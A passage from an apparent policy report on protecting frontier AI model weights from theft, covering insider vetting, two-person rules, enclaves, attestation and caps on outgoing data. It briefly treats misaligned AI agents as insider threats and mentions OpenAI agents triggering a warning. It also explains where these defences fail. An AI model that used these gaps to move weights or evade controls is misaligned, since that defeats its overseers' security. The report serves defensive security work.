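### Cost and construction time

Basic physical security is cheap compared with the equipment inside an AI data centre. After the Metcalf attack, the Indiana utility Vectren planned to spend $2.9 million on better fences, access control, cameras and motion detectors at its critical substations. That is less than a third of the value of the $10 million server rack that thieves stole on its way to Texas. An AI campus is much larger than a substation, but cost is unlikely to stop a developer from installing fences and cameras.

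Specialised construction is harder to price, and there seems to be no published figure for shielding a full-sized AI hall. In *Leasing SCIF Space*, Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore (2025) warn that upgrading an existing SCIF can cost more than rebuilding it, because the shielding has to go into the walls, ceilings and doors. A tenant may also need the landlord's consent and has to move out during the work, which would be very expensive for a developer in the middle of a training run.

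A stricter version of the ICD 705 rules for secure rooms, announced in 2025, would have forced many contractors to rebuild. The government has since backed away from the timetable. Cushman & Wakefield's *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* reports that in May 2026 officials withdrew the requirement for contractors to plan their upgrades. The 2021 specifications remain in force, but officials expect to issue a revised version that could also apply to existing rooms. A developer that builds to today's rules may therefore have to rebuild later.

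The time estimates are fairly consistent. Stolley and colleagues put accreditation alone at 12 to 18 months, and Cushman & Wakefield estimate 12 to 24 months or longer for planning, construction and accreditation together. Both firms earn money from clients who need secure space, so they have some reason to encourage an early start. Even so, the SL5 Task Force wants a laboratory to be able to switch to full protection within six months, which is half the lowest estimate. Letting a company accredit its own site would shorten the wait for approval, but the secure space would still have to be built.

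The SL5 draft requires every place from which staff can reach the protected network to be a Red Zone, so the work extends beyond data centres to sites such as a research office in San Francisco. Offices like this are often in shared, rented buildings with many windows, which makes them some of the hardest places to convert.

A developer can avoid part of the expense by planning security early. The Security Industry Association's first principle is to involve security staff before anyone buys land or signs a lease. At that stage a developer can still choose a site with enough land around it, keep other tenants' pipes out of the critical halls, and leave room for vestibules and shielding that it may not install for years.

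## Vetting and watching the people with access

Walls and a five-minute guard response don't stop an engineer whose badge opens the door. Nuclear specialists take insider threats seriously because of their industry's history. In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan point out that insiders carried out or helped with every theft of weapons-usable nuclear material for which the circumstances are known.

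An insider-risk programme vets and monitors people who have legitimate access, limits what they can reach, and responds to threats from them. American law requires defence contractors, nuclear plants and power companies to have at least parts of one.

### Cleared contractors

A company that handles classified information for the US government must follow 32 CFR part 117, the National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual. The company decides which employees need access, and the government decides whether they can be trusted with it. Those employees fill in a long questionnaire, the SF-86, about foreign contacts, debts, drug use and criminal record. Government investigators check the answers, and an official weighs the results under 13 guidelines, including ones on foreign influence and financial trouble.

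The Department of Energy's *Personnel Security* order defines a clearance as a determination that someone is eligible for access, but it also requires a "need-to-know" before they can see a particular secret. A developer could likewise vet 500 people but give only 20 of them access to the weights.

Vetting continues after an employee is cleared. Employees must report foreign travel and certain foreign contacts, and the company must report damaging information it learns about them. A sample manual for contractors, FISWG's *Standard Practices and Procedures*, has attachments on reporting foreign travel and on graduated disciplinary actions. The government has largely replaced reinvestigations every five or ten years with continuous checks of official and financial records. The company ends an employee's access when they leave, but their duty of secrecy continues.

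President Obama added further requirements with Executive Order 13587 in October 2011, after Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst, gave WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of documents. National minimum standards followed in November 2012. NIST's summary, which Thiergart and colleagues reproduce, lists the main duties: a senior official in charge, one team that brings together technical and personnel information, monitoring of classified computers, staff training and self-assessments. Part 117 puts similar duties on contractors.

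### Nuclear plants and the grid

Nuclear operators vet their own staff under federal rules. The eCFR's *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants* covers anyone who enters sensitive areas without an escort, and anyone who could harm safety or security by electronic means, including remotely. A rule for model weights would need to cover that second group.

Before granting access, the operator must:

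- verify the applicant's identity and get signed consent
- check three years of employment, the full credit history and the criminal record
- talk to references who are neither close family nor members of the household
- have a psychologist or psychiatrist assess the applicant, using a standard test

The operator repeats the criminal and credit checks at least every five years, or every three for people in critical roles, which include network administrators. Managers must re-approve the list of people allowed into each of the plant's most important areas at least every 31 days. Everyone in the programme learns to notice worrying behaviour in colleagues and must report it. If another plant has barred someone, the operator can't admit that person, even under escort, until they have gone through the full process again.

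A separate fitness-for-duty programme covers drugs, alcohol and fatigue. Operators must currently run at least one random drug and alcohol test a year for every two people in the programme. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposal published in June, would lower that rate for most employees and let operators escort construction workers instead of testing them. The commission estimates that the whole package, which also loosens physical security rules, would save the industry $557 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years.

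Ho Nieh, chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), argues in *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements* that the old rules reflect "the threats and technologies of the past". The Union of Concerned Scientists replies in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that the changes are simply meant to save reactor owners money. The commission does not appear to have adopted a final rule by early December. Anyone who wants to copy "the nuclear standard" for AI should therefore specify whether they mean the old rules or the proposed ones.

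The grid's rule is much lighter. Under NERC's *CIP-004-7*, a power company must confirm the identity of anyone, including contractors, with access to its more important control systems, check seven years of their criminal history, and repeat the assessment at least every seven years. Every quarter, it must check who has access against its authorisation records. When someone's employment ends, it has 24 hours to remove their remote access and unescorted physical access.

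Federal regulators approved revised grid standards in FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026), and Morgan Lewis' *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026) lists CIP-004 among the most affected. The Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) gives a start date in 2028. An earlier draft explanation, NERC's *Technical Rationale and Justification for Reliability Standard CIP-004-7* (2023), kept the seven-year interval between background checks but exempted first responders in an emergency. AI sites will need a similar exception because there is no time to vet a fire crew when it arrives.

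The 24-hour deadline is easy to adopt and probably worth adopting. The seven-year interval is too long, because an engineer could join a frontier developer, work on several generations of models and leave before the first recheck. Linwei Ding began copying Google's files only three years after he joined.

### Whether the programmes work

The US government has the most thorough vetting of the three systems, and its failures are well documented.

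| Person | Employer | How long it went on | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aldrich Ames | CIA | Nearly 9 years, to 1994 | A long search after the Soviet Union arrested and killed CIA sources |
| Robert Hanssen | FBI | About 22 years with gaps, to 2001 | A file that the FBI bought from a former Russian intelligence officer |
| Ana Montes | Defense Intelligence Agency | 16 years, to 2001 | An intelligence lead that an investigator matched to her |
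| Joshua Schulte | CIA | About 11 months from theft to discovery, in 2017 | WikiLeaks published the stolen files |
| Jack Teixeira | Air National Guard | Over a year, to 2023 | Documents he had posted online spread |

All five had clearances. Ames passed two polygraph tests while he was spying for Moscow, and Montes was already working for Cuba when she joined the agency.

The Schulte case most resembles a theft of weights because he copied hacking tools and left the originals in place. A CIA task force concluded in 2017 that if he had given them to a foreign state instead of a publisher, the agency might still not have known about the theft. An AI developer could also miss a theft, and it would not have the disappearance of intelligence sources to alert it.

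The Air Force inspector general's report on Teixeira found that some members of his unit knew about as many as four separate incidents of questionable behaviour, and that some deliberately failed to report all they knew. The inspector general judged that if they had come forward, security officials would probably have stopped the leak several months earlier. The Air Force disciplined 15 people. A background check couldn't have revealed what his colleagues already knew, so the nuclear industry's duty to report seems more useful than a longer questionnaire.

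Reviews of the programmes mostly measure whether an agency has set one up. In 2015 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined six parts of the Defense Department. All six had begun programmes that included the minimum standards, but they had not consistently adopted the further elements the auditors recommended. We can learn little from this about how many spies the programmes caught or deterred.

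Collections of cases don't answer that question either. Katherine Herbig's *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (2017), a Defense Department study, covers 209 people, or about three a year. That is a very low rate, given that roughly four million Americans have been eligible for access to classified information in recent years. But the study could include only known spies. There is also no comparable group of unvetted people with the same secrets, so the study can't show whether vetting kept hundreds of spies out or the rate would have been low anyway.

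Nuclear plants also provide little evidence of which security standards work. American reactors have never had a radiological release caused by sabotage, but neither have most countries' reactors, and the standards differ between countries. In 2014, somebody drained the oil from a turbine at Belgium's Doel 4 reactor, causing more than $100 million in damage. The culprit was almost certainly an insider, but investigators never publicly identified them.

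The evidence suggests that vetting can screen out some people with a criminal record, serious debts or a false identity, and may deter others. It is poor at spotting someone who will become a threat three years later, and even worse at spotting a trained agent with a clean past. A developer therefore has to limit what any trusted person can do alone.

### Five tiers in the SL5 draft

Thiergart and colleagues propose a private version of the clearance system. Each job gets one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to how much access it gives to the protected models and the systems that guard them. SenL-1 is ordinary corporate access, and SenL-5 is for custodians of the weights.

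Everyone completes a "Private SF-86", modelled on the government form. The company checks the answers only against sources it can lawfully use. For the top two tiers, it also interviews the applicant and references. It repeats the screening every 18 months for the bottom tier and every 13 months for the top tier, or sooner if the person moves to a more sensitive job or something raises concern.

Duties also increase by tier. The lowest two tiers require a standard confidentiality agreement and consent to monitoring. At SenL-3, people must also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. SenL-4 adds a duty to give notice of travel, and SenL-5 adds restrictions after the person leaves. A rule about second jobs would have applied to Ding, who had a post at a Chinese start-up, but it could have been enforced only if he had reported the post or somebody had noticed it.

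| | Cleared contractors | Nuclear plants | Power grid | SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Government | Plant operator | Power company | Developer |
| Main check | Full government investigation | Criminal, credit and job history; psychological assessment | Identity and seven-year criminal history | Disclosure form; interviews for top tiers |
| Routine recheck | Continuous | 5 years; 3 for critical roles | 7 years | 13 to 18 months |

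The draft requires rechecks every 13 months, far more often than the nuclear or grid rules do, but frequency can't make up for poor sources. Someone recruited by a foreign intelligence officer is unlikely to have acquired a new criminal record since the last check.

Thiergart and colleagues describe their tiers as the closest private companies can feasibly come to government clearances, but call private vetting "inherently limited". They suggest that companies may need classified contracts, shared government information or a new law. The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, which appears to be a later version of the control, sets out two paths. A formal government partnership gives the strongest assurance but may need new legal authority. The five private tiers can work without the government but would "benefit greatly" from its information.

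### The two-person rule and escorts

To limit what a single insider can do, the SL5 draft requires at least two authorised people to be present in a Red Zone, its hardened area, at all times. Two people, including at least one SenL-5 custodian, must also approve critical operations on the weights. The National Security Agency announced a similar rule for its system administrators in 2013, after Edward Snowden, a contractor with administrator access, took a huge collection of its secrets.

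A simple calculation shows why this helps. Suppose that one in every thousand people with access would steal the weights in a given year if they could, and that they decide independently. If 200 people can each act alone, the chance that at least one is willing is

$1 - 0.999^{200} \approx 0.18$

With only 20 such people, the chance falls to about 0.02. If a theft also takes two of those 20, it falls to roughly

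$\binom{20}{2} \times 0.001^2 \approx 0.0002$

or one in 5,000. The real benefit is smaller, because people don't decide independently. One may recruit, threaten or fool the other, or the second person may approve requests out of habit. NIST suggests rotating the pairs to make collusion harder. Even so, reducing the number of people with access and requiring two of them for each sensitive action would probably do more than any questionnaire.

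The rule takes up staff time. Keeping one pair in a hall around the clock takes 336 hours of work a week, or more than eight full-time jobs before allowing for holidays and illness. Hardware in large clusters breaks daily, and anyone below SenL-5, including a SenL-4 employee or a vendor's technician, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout. A busy site would need many escorts, all with top-tier access, which makes it harder to keep that group small.

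Offices are an even bigger problem. Red Zones include every place from which staff can reach the protected network, so a researcher at SenL-3 would apparently need an escort at their own desk. A laboratory would have to either move most of its researchers to the top tier or pay for escorts. The later screening control refers to unescorted access to "Weight Enclaves", the innermost systems that hold the weights, so the Task Force may be narrowing the requirement. It should, because a top tier that includes half the company isn't selective enough.

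AI agents complicate vetting and monitoring because some now have the kind of access that only employees used to have. Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* argues that they fit the usual definition of an insider, which is anyone whose authorised access could do harm, because companies are giving models authorised access to networks and sensitive data. OpenAI's agents showed in July 2026 that the risk is real. Thiergart and colleagues also treat a misaligned model as a distinct kind of insider. They expect many defences against states to help, but leave specific measures for later versions. Background checks and threats of prison won't work on AI agents. Two copies of one model also shouldn't count as two people under the two-person rule, because they are likely to share the same faults.

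### What a private company cannot check

US federal law provides for fingerprint checks of nuclear operators' staff against the FBI's criminal records, through a process set out in rules that FindLaw reproduces. Frontier AI developers have no comparable authority. Private employers in the United States also can't check whether an applicant is known to the intelligence services, but Australian infrastructure companies in effect can through AusCheck.

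In June 2026, the Trump administration offered to help willing AI companies with vetting. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, published in Just Security, suggests that the government keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation. This could work, but an employee might lose a job over a claim that neither they nor their employer can examine. It could also be slow. The government's backlog of background investigations reached about 725,000 in 2018, though it has fallen a lot since.

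Employment law limits how far developers can vet people on their own. Most are based in California, where an employer that orders an investigative report on someone must disclose its nature and scope, get written permission and let the person ask for a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate that "a counterintelligence assessment is not something that should be shared" with a job candidate, according to Just Security.

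Lyons has a point about counterintelligence, but that doesn't mean all vetting has to be secret. The nuclear rule also requires signed consent, and it lets people review the information and correct mistakes. Anyone refused access must be told why and can ask for an impartial internal review. Just Security proposes overriding California's procedures only for defined sensitive jobs, which is sensible if those jobs are few. Otherwise, a company could classify everyone's job as sensitive.

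Federal law adds other limits. Private employers mostly can't use polygraphs. They generally can't reject people for their national origin, or prefer citizens over permanent residents and refugees, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. Disability law restricts medical tests, including some psychological ones. The nuclear industry can vet people more thoroughly because a regulation requires it to. A binding rule for weights would burden companies, but it would also give them a legal basis for checks they would otherwise hesitate to make. The SL5 draft doesn't settle how far employers can monitor staff in California and Illinois, which have strict privacy laws, or how to screen people who are not American citizens or who work abroad.

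Government clearances normally require citizenship, so an AI developer that copied the rules for classified work would lose much of its talent, perhaps to competitors in China. Just Security cites an estimate that in July 2023 about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated. Many of them have since become citizens or permanent residents, so a citizenship rule would exclude fewer than 70%, but still a lot of people. In one recent count, 38% of researchers who published at leading AI conferences had earned their first degree in China.

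When the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company couldn't screen its users by nationality, so it suspended access for everyone, including its own foreign employees. According to reporting cited by Just Security, officials had earlier floated barring foreign staff at American laboratories from frontier models, until the industry objected.

Export law also offers a better approach. One rule on military technology is based on "substantive contacts" instead of nationality alone: regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, and business ties. Just Security recommends checks of this kind for people who use unreleased models, and stricter ones for the few who could move raw weights. Ding's job at a start-up was a much more useful warning than his nationality, because many honest engineers share that nationality.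 But some cases would still need an export licence for each person, and no general exception covers Chinese nationals.

### Open research and other companies' staff

AI researchers are used to discussing their work freely, and much of the field's progress has come from that. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts considered it highly feasible for every class of attacker to obtain know-how through people. Casual conversations and conference talks can be enough to reveal it. The strongest protection for research ideas would include dividing staff into compartments and restricting their travel and communication.

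Protecting weights requires less vetting and monitoring of staff than protecting methods, because nobody can pass on the weights file in conversation and few people need direct access to it. A developer can therefore be strict about a small group of custodians and fairly relaxed about everyone else. It can't do this if it also wants to keep its methods from a foreign state, so a regulator should specify whether it is trying to protect the weights alone or the methods too.

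The staff of landlords and suppliers are harder to vet and watch because the developer doesn't hire them. A landlord's guard may watch the door to the computing hall, and a chip company's technician may service the machines inside. The group that got into Claude Mythos Preview included a contractor's worker, though the group seems to have been able only to use the model, not to obtain its weights.

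Rules in the older industries make the operator responsible for everyone with access, whoever employs them. A nuclear operator may accept a contractor's vetting programme, but only the operator can grant unescorted access. Its contracts must let it audit the contractor and any subcontractors at any time, without notice. The SL5 draft would likewise assign sensitivity levels to the staff of outside developers. A frontier developer could write the nuclear terms into its lease, but a landlord with many tenants might refuse them, or refuse to replace a guard whom one tenant distrusts. A law would have to require the landlord to cooperate, because the developer might be unable to meet a duty placed on it alone.

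### Security and dissent

An insider-risk programme looks for unhappy employees. NIST notes that a pattern of disgruntled behaviour and conflicts with colleagues often comes before some kinds of insider crime, and also warns about the privacy risks of using personnel records. A researcher who thinks the company is being reckless may also be unhappy and argue with colleagues. A programme that treats such researchers as threats could drive out the people most likely to report bad security.

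The most prominent example is OpenAI, which announced on 9 October 2026 that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information (Associated Press, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

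The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right. A company protecting secrets has to be able to dismiss people who mishandle them, including people with good motives. But OpenAI wrote the policies, ran the investigation and chose the punishment, and the researchers' work could have embarrassed it. Even if OpenAI was right, its other employees may now be less willing to talk to an evaluator.

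In an earlier dispute with OpenAI, Leopold Aschenbrenner said that the company had dismissed him in 2024 partly because of a memo he had sent to the board about weak protection against foreign spies. OpenAI denied that the memo had contributed. It would be bad for weight security if employees came to believe that pointing out a weakness was a security offence.

Some laws protect whistleblowers. California's SB 53 protects safety staff who report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to act. Independent evaluators aren't on that list, so the law might not have protected a conversation with METR. SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people who confidentially give trade secrets to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation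 of law. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

The older regimes go further in some respects. Federal law protects nuclear workers who raise safety concerns, and the NRC can penalise an operator that retaliates. A 2012 presidential directive forbids agencies to punish whistleblowers by revoking their clearances. Executive Order 13587 bars insider-threat programmes from trying to deter or detect disclosures that whistleblower law protects. These protections are imperfect, particularly for clearances, because American courts are reluctant to second-guess a decision to revoke one.

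A vetting rule for AI developers should copy those limits along with the background checks. It should let employees take security concerns to a named regulator, and to any evaluator the company has agreed to work with, as long as they do not hand over weights, keys or a detailed account of the defences. Anyone who loses access over a disputed disclosure should also get a review by someone outside the management chain. The nuclear rule suspends access during such a review, which protects the site while the facts are in doubt. An AI company could do the same without dismissing anyone.

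## Controls on the computers that hold the weights

A company can tell its staff not to copy the weights, and it can also configure its computers to block copying. These controls also work against outsiders and against employees nobody has reason to suspect. American government agencies choose their controls from a catalogue that NIST maintains, and the main proposals for AI data centres build on the same catalogue.

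### The catalogue and its overlays

The catalogue, SP 800-53, contains more than 1,000 security and privacy controls in 20 families, such as access control and supply chain risk. Each control is a short instruction, often with blanks for the organisation to fill in. Control IA-3, for example, requires an organisation to identify and authenticate certain devices before they connect, and the organisation specifies which devices. An agency starts from a baseline, which is a ready-made selection of controls for systems of low, moderate or high impact, and adjusts it.

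An overlay is a published set of changes that adapts the catalogue to one kind of system, by filling in blanks or adding guidance. Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft SL5 standard as an overlay so that a company already using SP 800-53 can see exactly what is new. Some examples:

| Control | What the catalogue leaves open | What the SL5 draft adds |
|---|---|---|
| Device identification (IA-3) | Which devices | AI accelerators that handle the weights |
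| Authorised software (CM-7(5)) | Which programs, and how often to review the list | Only tested and signed code may touch the weights; review frequency still open |
| Preventing the removal of data (SC-7(10)) | How often to test | A hardware cap on outgoing data; test frequency still open |
| Diversity of technology (SC-29) | Which components | Encryption devices from two suppliers on every link between sites |

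The blanks let one catalogue serve both a tax office and a weapons laboratory, but they can also make a control meaningless. A developer could test its defences against data theft once every ten years and still satisfy the wording of SC-7(10). A regulator that adopted the catalogue for model weights would have to fill in the important blanks itself.

SP 800-53 is generally voluntary for private companies, but *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* points out that federal contractors must implement it under purchasing rules and FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for government use. An AI overlay could become binding in the same way, for instance if the Pentagon adopted one for the framework that Congress ordered in section 1513.

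NIST is already writing overlays for AI. Its planning outline, *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline Jan2026* (2026), includes a volume of security controls for AI developers. NIST planned to release drafts through 2026 and 2027 and finish the series in 2027, if it had the resources.

### Two gap analyses

In 2026, two organisations looked for places where existing security guidance doesn't fit AI data centres. FAI, which published its analysis in February, surveyed widely used standards, including SP 800-53, NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, the international standard ISO 27001, SOC 2 (an auditing standard for service companies) and the Cloud Security Alliance's lists of controls. It examined the assumptions in these standards about network layout, where a defender can block traffic and how much the defender can see, then looked for those that fail in a cluster that trains frontier models.

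NIST's draft, SP 800-239, followed in July. In it, Guo and Tomlinson compare AI data centres with high-performance computing systems, the supercomputers that scientists use for simulations. NIST had already published a threat analysis and an overlay for supercomputers, so they could concentrate on differences in hardware, software, workflow and storage. They describe 14 groups of threats and challenges and suggest measures against them.

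Supercomputers are a good comparison for the hardware in an AI data centre, since both join thousands of processors with very fast networks. They are a poorer guide to the customer-facing side because they seldom handle requests from the public. Guo and Tomlinson therefore expect much more of the access zone in an AI data centre, which has to route, filter and log those requests.

The NIST draft covers only the computing environment, and leaves the site perimeter, power and cooling, the supply chain and staff to related work. Guo and Tomlinson describe threats from suppliers and insiders, but their draft has no rules on guards, vetting or where a developer should buy its chips. NIST's comment period closed on 25 September 2026, and neither a final version nor the related work appears to have come out by early December.

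Both analyses are based on documents and reference designs, so they can show what a standard leaves out but not how often those omissions have led to a breach.

### Where ordinary controls fall short

A typical company inspects traffic with firewalls at the edge of its network and at checkpoints between internal segments. In a training cluster, most of the traffic is internal. Tens of thousands of accelerators exchange model updates in short, intense bursts, often writing directly to one another's memory to save time. FAI found that the inspection points existing standards rely on "simply don't exist" in these networks, and that ordinary corporate monitoring tools may not work at such speeds.

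The defender has to treat much of the cluster's interior as a single zone and concentrate on what enters it, what runs in it and what leaves it. A compromised machine is therefore more serious there than it would be in an office.

Guo and Tomlinson recommend "zero trust", in which the system checks every request from every user, device and program, wherever it comes from. They write that this prevents an attacker from stealing the model even after compromising one component. That is too optimistic, because if the compromised component normally reads the weights, its requests will look legitimate and the system will probably approve them.

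The management network is a separate weakness. Each server contains a baseboard management controller, a small extra computer that administrators use over this network to restart the server, change how it boots and update its firmware without visiting it. FAI warns that an intruder who controls the management network can spread across the whole cluster. It recommends treating the network as "Tier-0", the most privileged class of system, by isolating it, tightening access and monitoring it where possible. This should be one of the easier gaps to close, since management traffic is light compared with training traffic. At a rented site, though, the management network belongs to the cloud provider, and the developer can only ask for these protections in the contract.

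Firmware, the software built into a component, runs beneath the operating system. Malicious firmware can remain after staff reinstall the operating system or replace the disk, so wiping a server doesn't guarantee that an intruder has gone. Accelerators, network cards, switches and storage controllers all have their own firmware, and the security of the weights depends on all of it. Very few companies make the most important parts, so buyers have little power to insist on changes.

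Thiergart and colleagues urge developers to approach chip makers while a chip's architecture is still under discussion, because new security features take years to develop. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, warns that AI data centres depend on some parts made in China. It calls on governments to map those dependencies and move production elsewhere, but this would come too late for the sites now under construction.

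Checkpoints need tighter controls than the ordinary backups they resemble, which companies sensibly copy freely and keep within easy reach. FAI found that existing standards do not sufficiently cover access to checkpoints or their integrity, and recommends protecting the storage that holds them as a high-privilege system. Integrity matters because a cluster that restarts from an altered checkpoint will continue training the altered model.

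Guo and Tomlinson discuss checkpoints mainly as a way to recover from failures, but one of their suggestions might also help against theft. After a fault, a cluster can sometimes recompute only the part of a training step that it lost, without going back to a checkpoint. A developer able to rely on this might save fewer checkpoints, though it would still need some.

The last of these gaps is about money. Suppose a cluster has 100,000 accelerators that would each rent for $2 an hour, which are invented but plausible figures. Stopping it would cost $200,000 an hour, or $4.8 million a day, so someone who gets an ambiguous alarm might wait for better evidence before stopping the cluster.

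FAI recommends that developers write response plans in advance, with separate ones for weight theft, poisoned checkpoints and manipulated training data. Separate plans could save a lot of computing time. If staff suspect theft, they may be able to cut the outside connections and let the accelerators keep training. If they suspect tampering, they may be training a spoiled model, so stopping early could waste less. The plan should also name who can order a stop. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff saw a warning about its agents and let the test continue.

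### Isolated enclaves and signed code

The SL5 draft proposes two layers of isolation. The outer layer is a network that can span several buildings but has no connection to the outside world. Within it are "Weight Enclaves", which contain only the systems that need direct access to the weights, such as those that train, run or fine-tune the model. Each enclave must fit in a single facility, and no network may directly connect one enclave to another. All other work, including most research experiments that AI models write and run, happens in the outer network.

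Code can run inside an enclave only if the developer has tested, approved and cryptographically signed it. A signature is a number computed from the code with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and changing a single character of the code makes it invalid. The accelerators check the signatures and refuse to run unsigned code, even when an intruder controls the server that houses them.

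Thiergart and colleagues would ban interactive programming inside enclaves, so a researcher couldn't type a command and look at the result before deciding on the next one. Researchers often work this way in interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings, and when they try to find out why a training run has gone wrong. Under the ban, the code for each attempt would have to be tested and signed before it could run.

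Signing also shows only that somebody approved the code. Thiergart and colleagues note that operations approved individually can still leak data when combined. They suggest either having the hardware check the order of operations or allowing only larger blocks of code that the developer has verified as a whole. They leave open whether either approach is practical for training and research.

RAND's design for sites that run finished models is stricter, with one-way links and fixed software. Its most sensitive components rely on formal methods, which are mathematical proofs that a design meets its specification. Fixed software is feasible at a site that does one job with a trained model, but it would be very hard to use on a training cluster, where researchers change the code every day.

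### Encryption during use and its limits

Encryption usually protects data in storage and as it crosses a network, but a computer has to decrypt the weights to calculate with them. Confidential computing reduces this exposure by decrypting data only inside a protected area of the hardware, which is meant to keep the server's operating system, and even its operator, from reading the data.

The owner of the weights needs to know that such an area really exists at the other end. Attestation provides the evidence, in roughly these steps:

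1. The manufacturer builds a unique secret key into the chip.
2. When the chip starts up, it records a fingerprint of its firmware and settings.
3. The owner's key server sends a single-use challenge, and the chip signs the challenge and the fingerprint with its secret key.
4. The key server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with an approved list.
5. If everything matches, the key server sends the decryption key for the weights in a form that only the protected area can open.

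This would let a developer rent computers without having to trust everyone who works for the provider. Irregular, a security company that published a white paper on the subject with Anthropic, describes it as a promising part of a system for securing weights.

A developer may also want to put a model on a customer's own machines. In September 2026 the company OPAQUE published an open standard for this, the Weight Custody Manifest, which releases the decryption key only to hardware that passes attestation. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that OPAQUE ran this process on an Nvidia H100 accelerator and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds. The public test suite proves much less, because its 91 checks use synthetic evidence and skip the accelerator's cryptographic verification. Passing them shows that the logic works but does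 not verify any particular machine.

A more basic limit is that a valid signature can come from either a chip using its secret key or an attacker who has extracted that key. Pogorelec notes that physical attacks on confidential computing chips are "real and documented". Thiergart and colleagues add that chip makers exclude physical attacks from the threats they design against. They also found that Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators depend on a protected area in the server's main processor to isolate memory and verify code. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, removes that dependence.

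Attestation protects best against a remote hacker or a curious administrator, and least against someone who has long, unsupervised physical access to the machine. At a rented site, employees of the landlord or the cloud provider are best placed to get that access.

The forum post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* bases its case on this weakness. Anthropic had promised protection against corporate espionage teams, and the post argues that such a team at one of the cloud companies hosting Claude, acting on an executive's orders, would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists corporate espionage teams among the attackers its standard covers. It also requires outside partners to have security equivalent to Anthropic's, including protections against insiders and more than one reviewer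 for code changes.

Those requirements restrain a cloud company's employees, but they wouldn't stop its leaders from breaking the contract. That seems unlikely, because a provider caught stealing from a customer would lose many others. Still, the post is right that a developer's security can't be much better than its host's. Until chips can resist physical attack, a developer that relies on attestation also needs locked racks, a two-person rule and independent checks on the host.

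### Limiting how fast data can leave

An egress limit is a cap on how much data can leave a protected system in a given time. It is useful because it can work after other defences have failed. If hardware enforces the cap, an intruder who controls the computers inside still can't exceed it, even if nobody has noticed the intrusion.

The time needed to move a file is its size in bits divided by the speed of the connection. A 2-terabyte model is $1.6 \times 10^{13}$ bits. At 10 gigabits per second, that takes

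$\frac{1.6 \times 10^{13}}{10^{10}} = 1{,}600\ \text{seconds} \approx 27\ \text{minutes}$

At 1 megabit per second, it takes 16 million seconds, or about 185 days. A half-terabyte copy of the same model, in a 4-bit format, takes a quarter of the time:

| Cap on outgoing data | 2 terabytes | 0.5 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
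| 100 megabits per second | 1.9 days | 11 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 19 days | 4.6 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 46 days |

A developer should base its cap on the size of the smallest useful copy of the model, which may be much smaller than the file it uses in training.

The right cap depends on how quickly staff would catch an intruder. If they would reliably do so within 30 days, a cap of about 6 megabits per second would be enough, because a 2-terabyte transfer would take that long. If they might never notice, the transfer has to take longer than the weights stay valuable. If that is a year, the cap has to be about half a megabit per second, slower than most home broadband was 20 years ago. Google took about 19 months to discover Linwei Ding's copying, so it is safer to assume that staff might never notice.

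The SL5 draft leaves the size of the cap on outgoing data as an open question. Thiergart and colleagues want it to make theft infeasible "within acceptable time scales". They also want developers to track how much data goes out and watch for unusual patterns, with the cap as the last line of defence. A network cap can't stop someone from carrying out a drive, so developers still need searches and escorts.

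The method assumes that the model is much larger than the output that has to leave the enclave. A laboratory that uses its best model mainly for research can probably keep the output small enough. Thiergart and colleagues suggest discarding the model's intermediate reasoning and combining results before they leave. The model could also send out only a plan for an experiment, which a less capable model outside the enclave would run.

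Capping outbound traffic is harder when the model serves the public. A popular service that sent its users one terabyte of text a day would need an average of 93 megabits per second, and at that speed 2 terabytes could leave in about two days. The cap would also have to be well above the average to handle busy times. A theft that used the whole allowance would block customers' answers, which staff should notice quickly. For a public service, then, the cap gives the people monitoring it more time to respond, perhaps a few days, but their monitoring is still necessary.

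Training across several sites is harder still, because the legitimate traffic can be as large as the model. If two sites exchange a 2-terabyte update once a day, the link between them has to carry at least 185 megabits per second, and a complete copy of the weights could cross it in a day. A cap based only on size that allows the update would also allow the theft. Backing up checkpoints to a second site causes the same problem.

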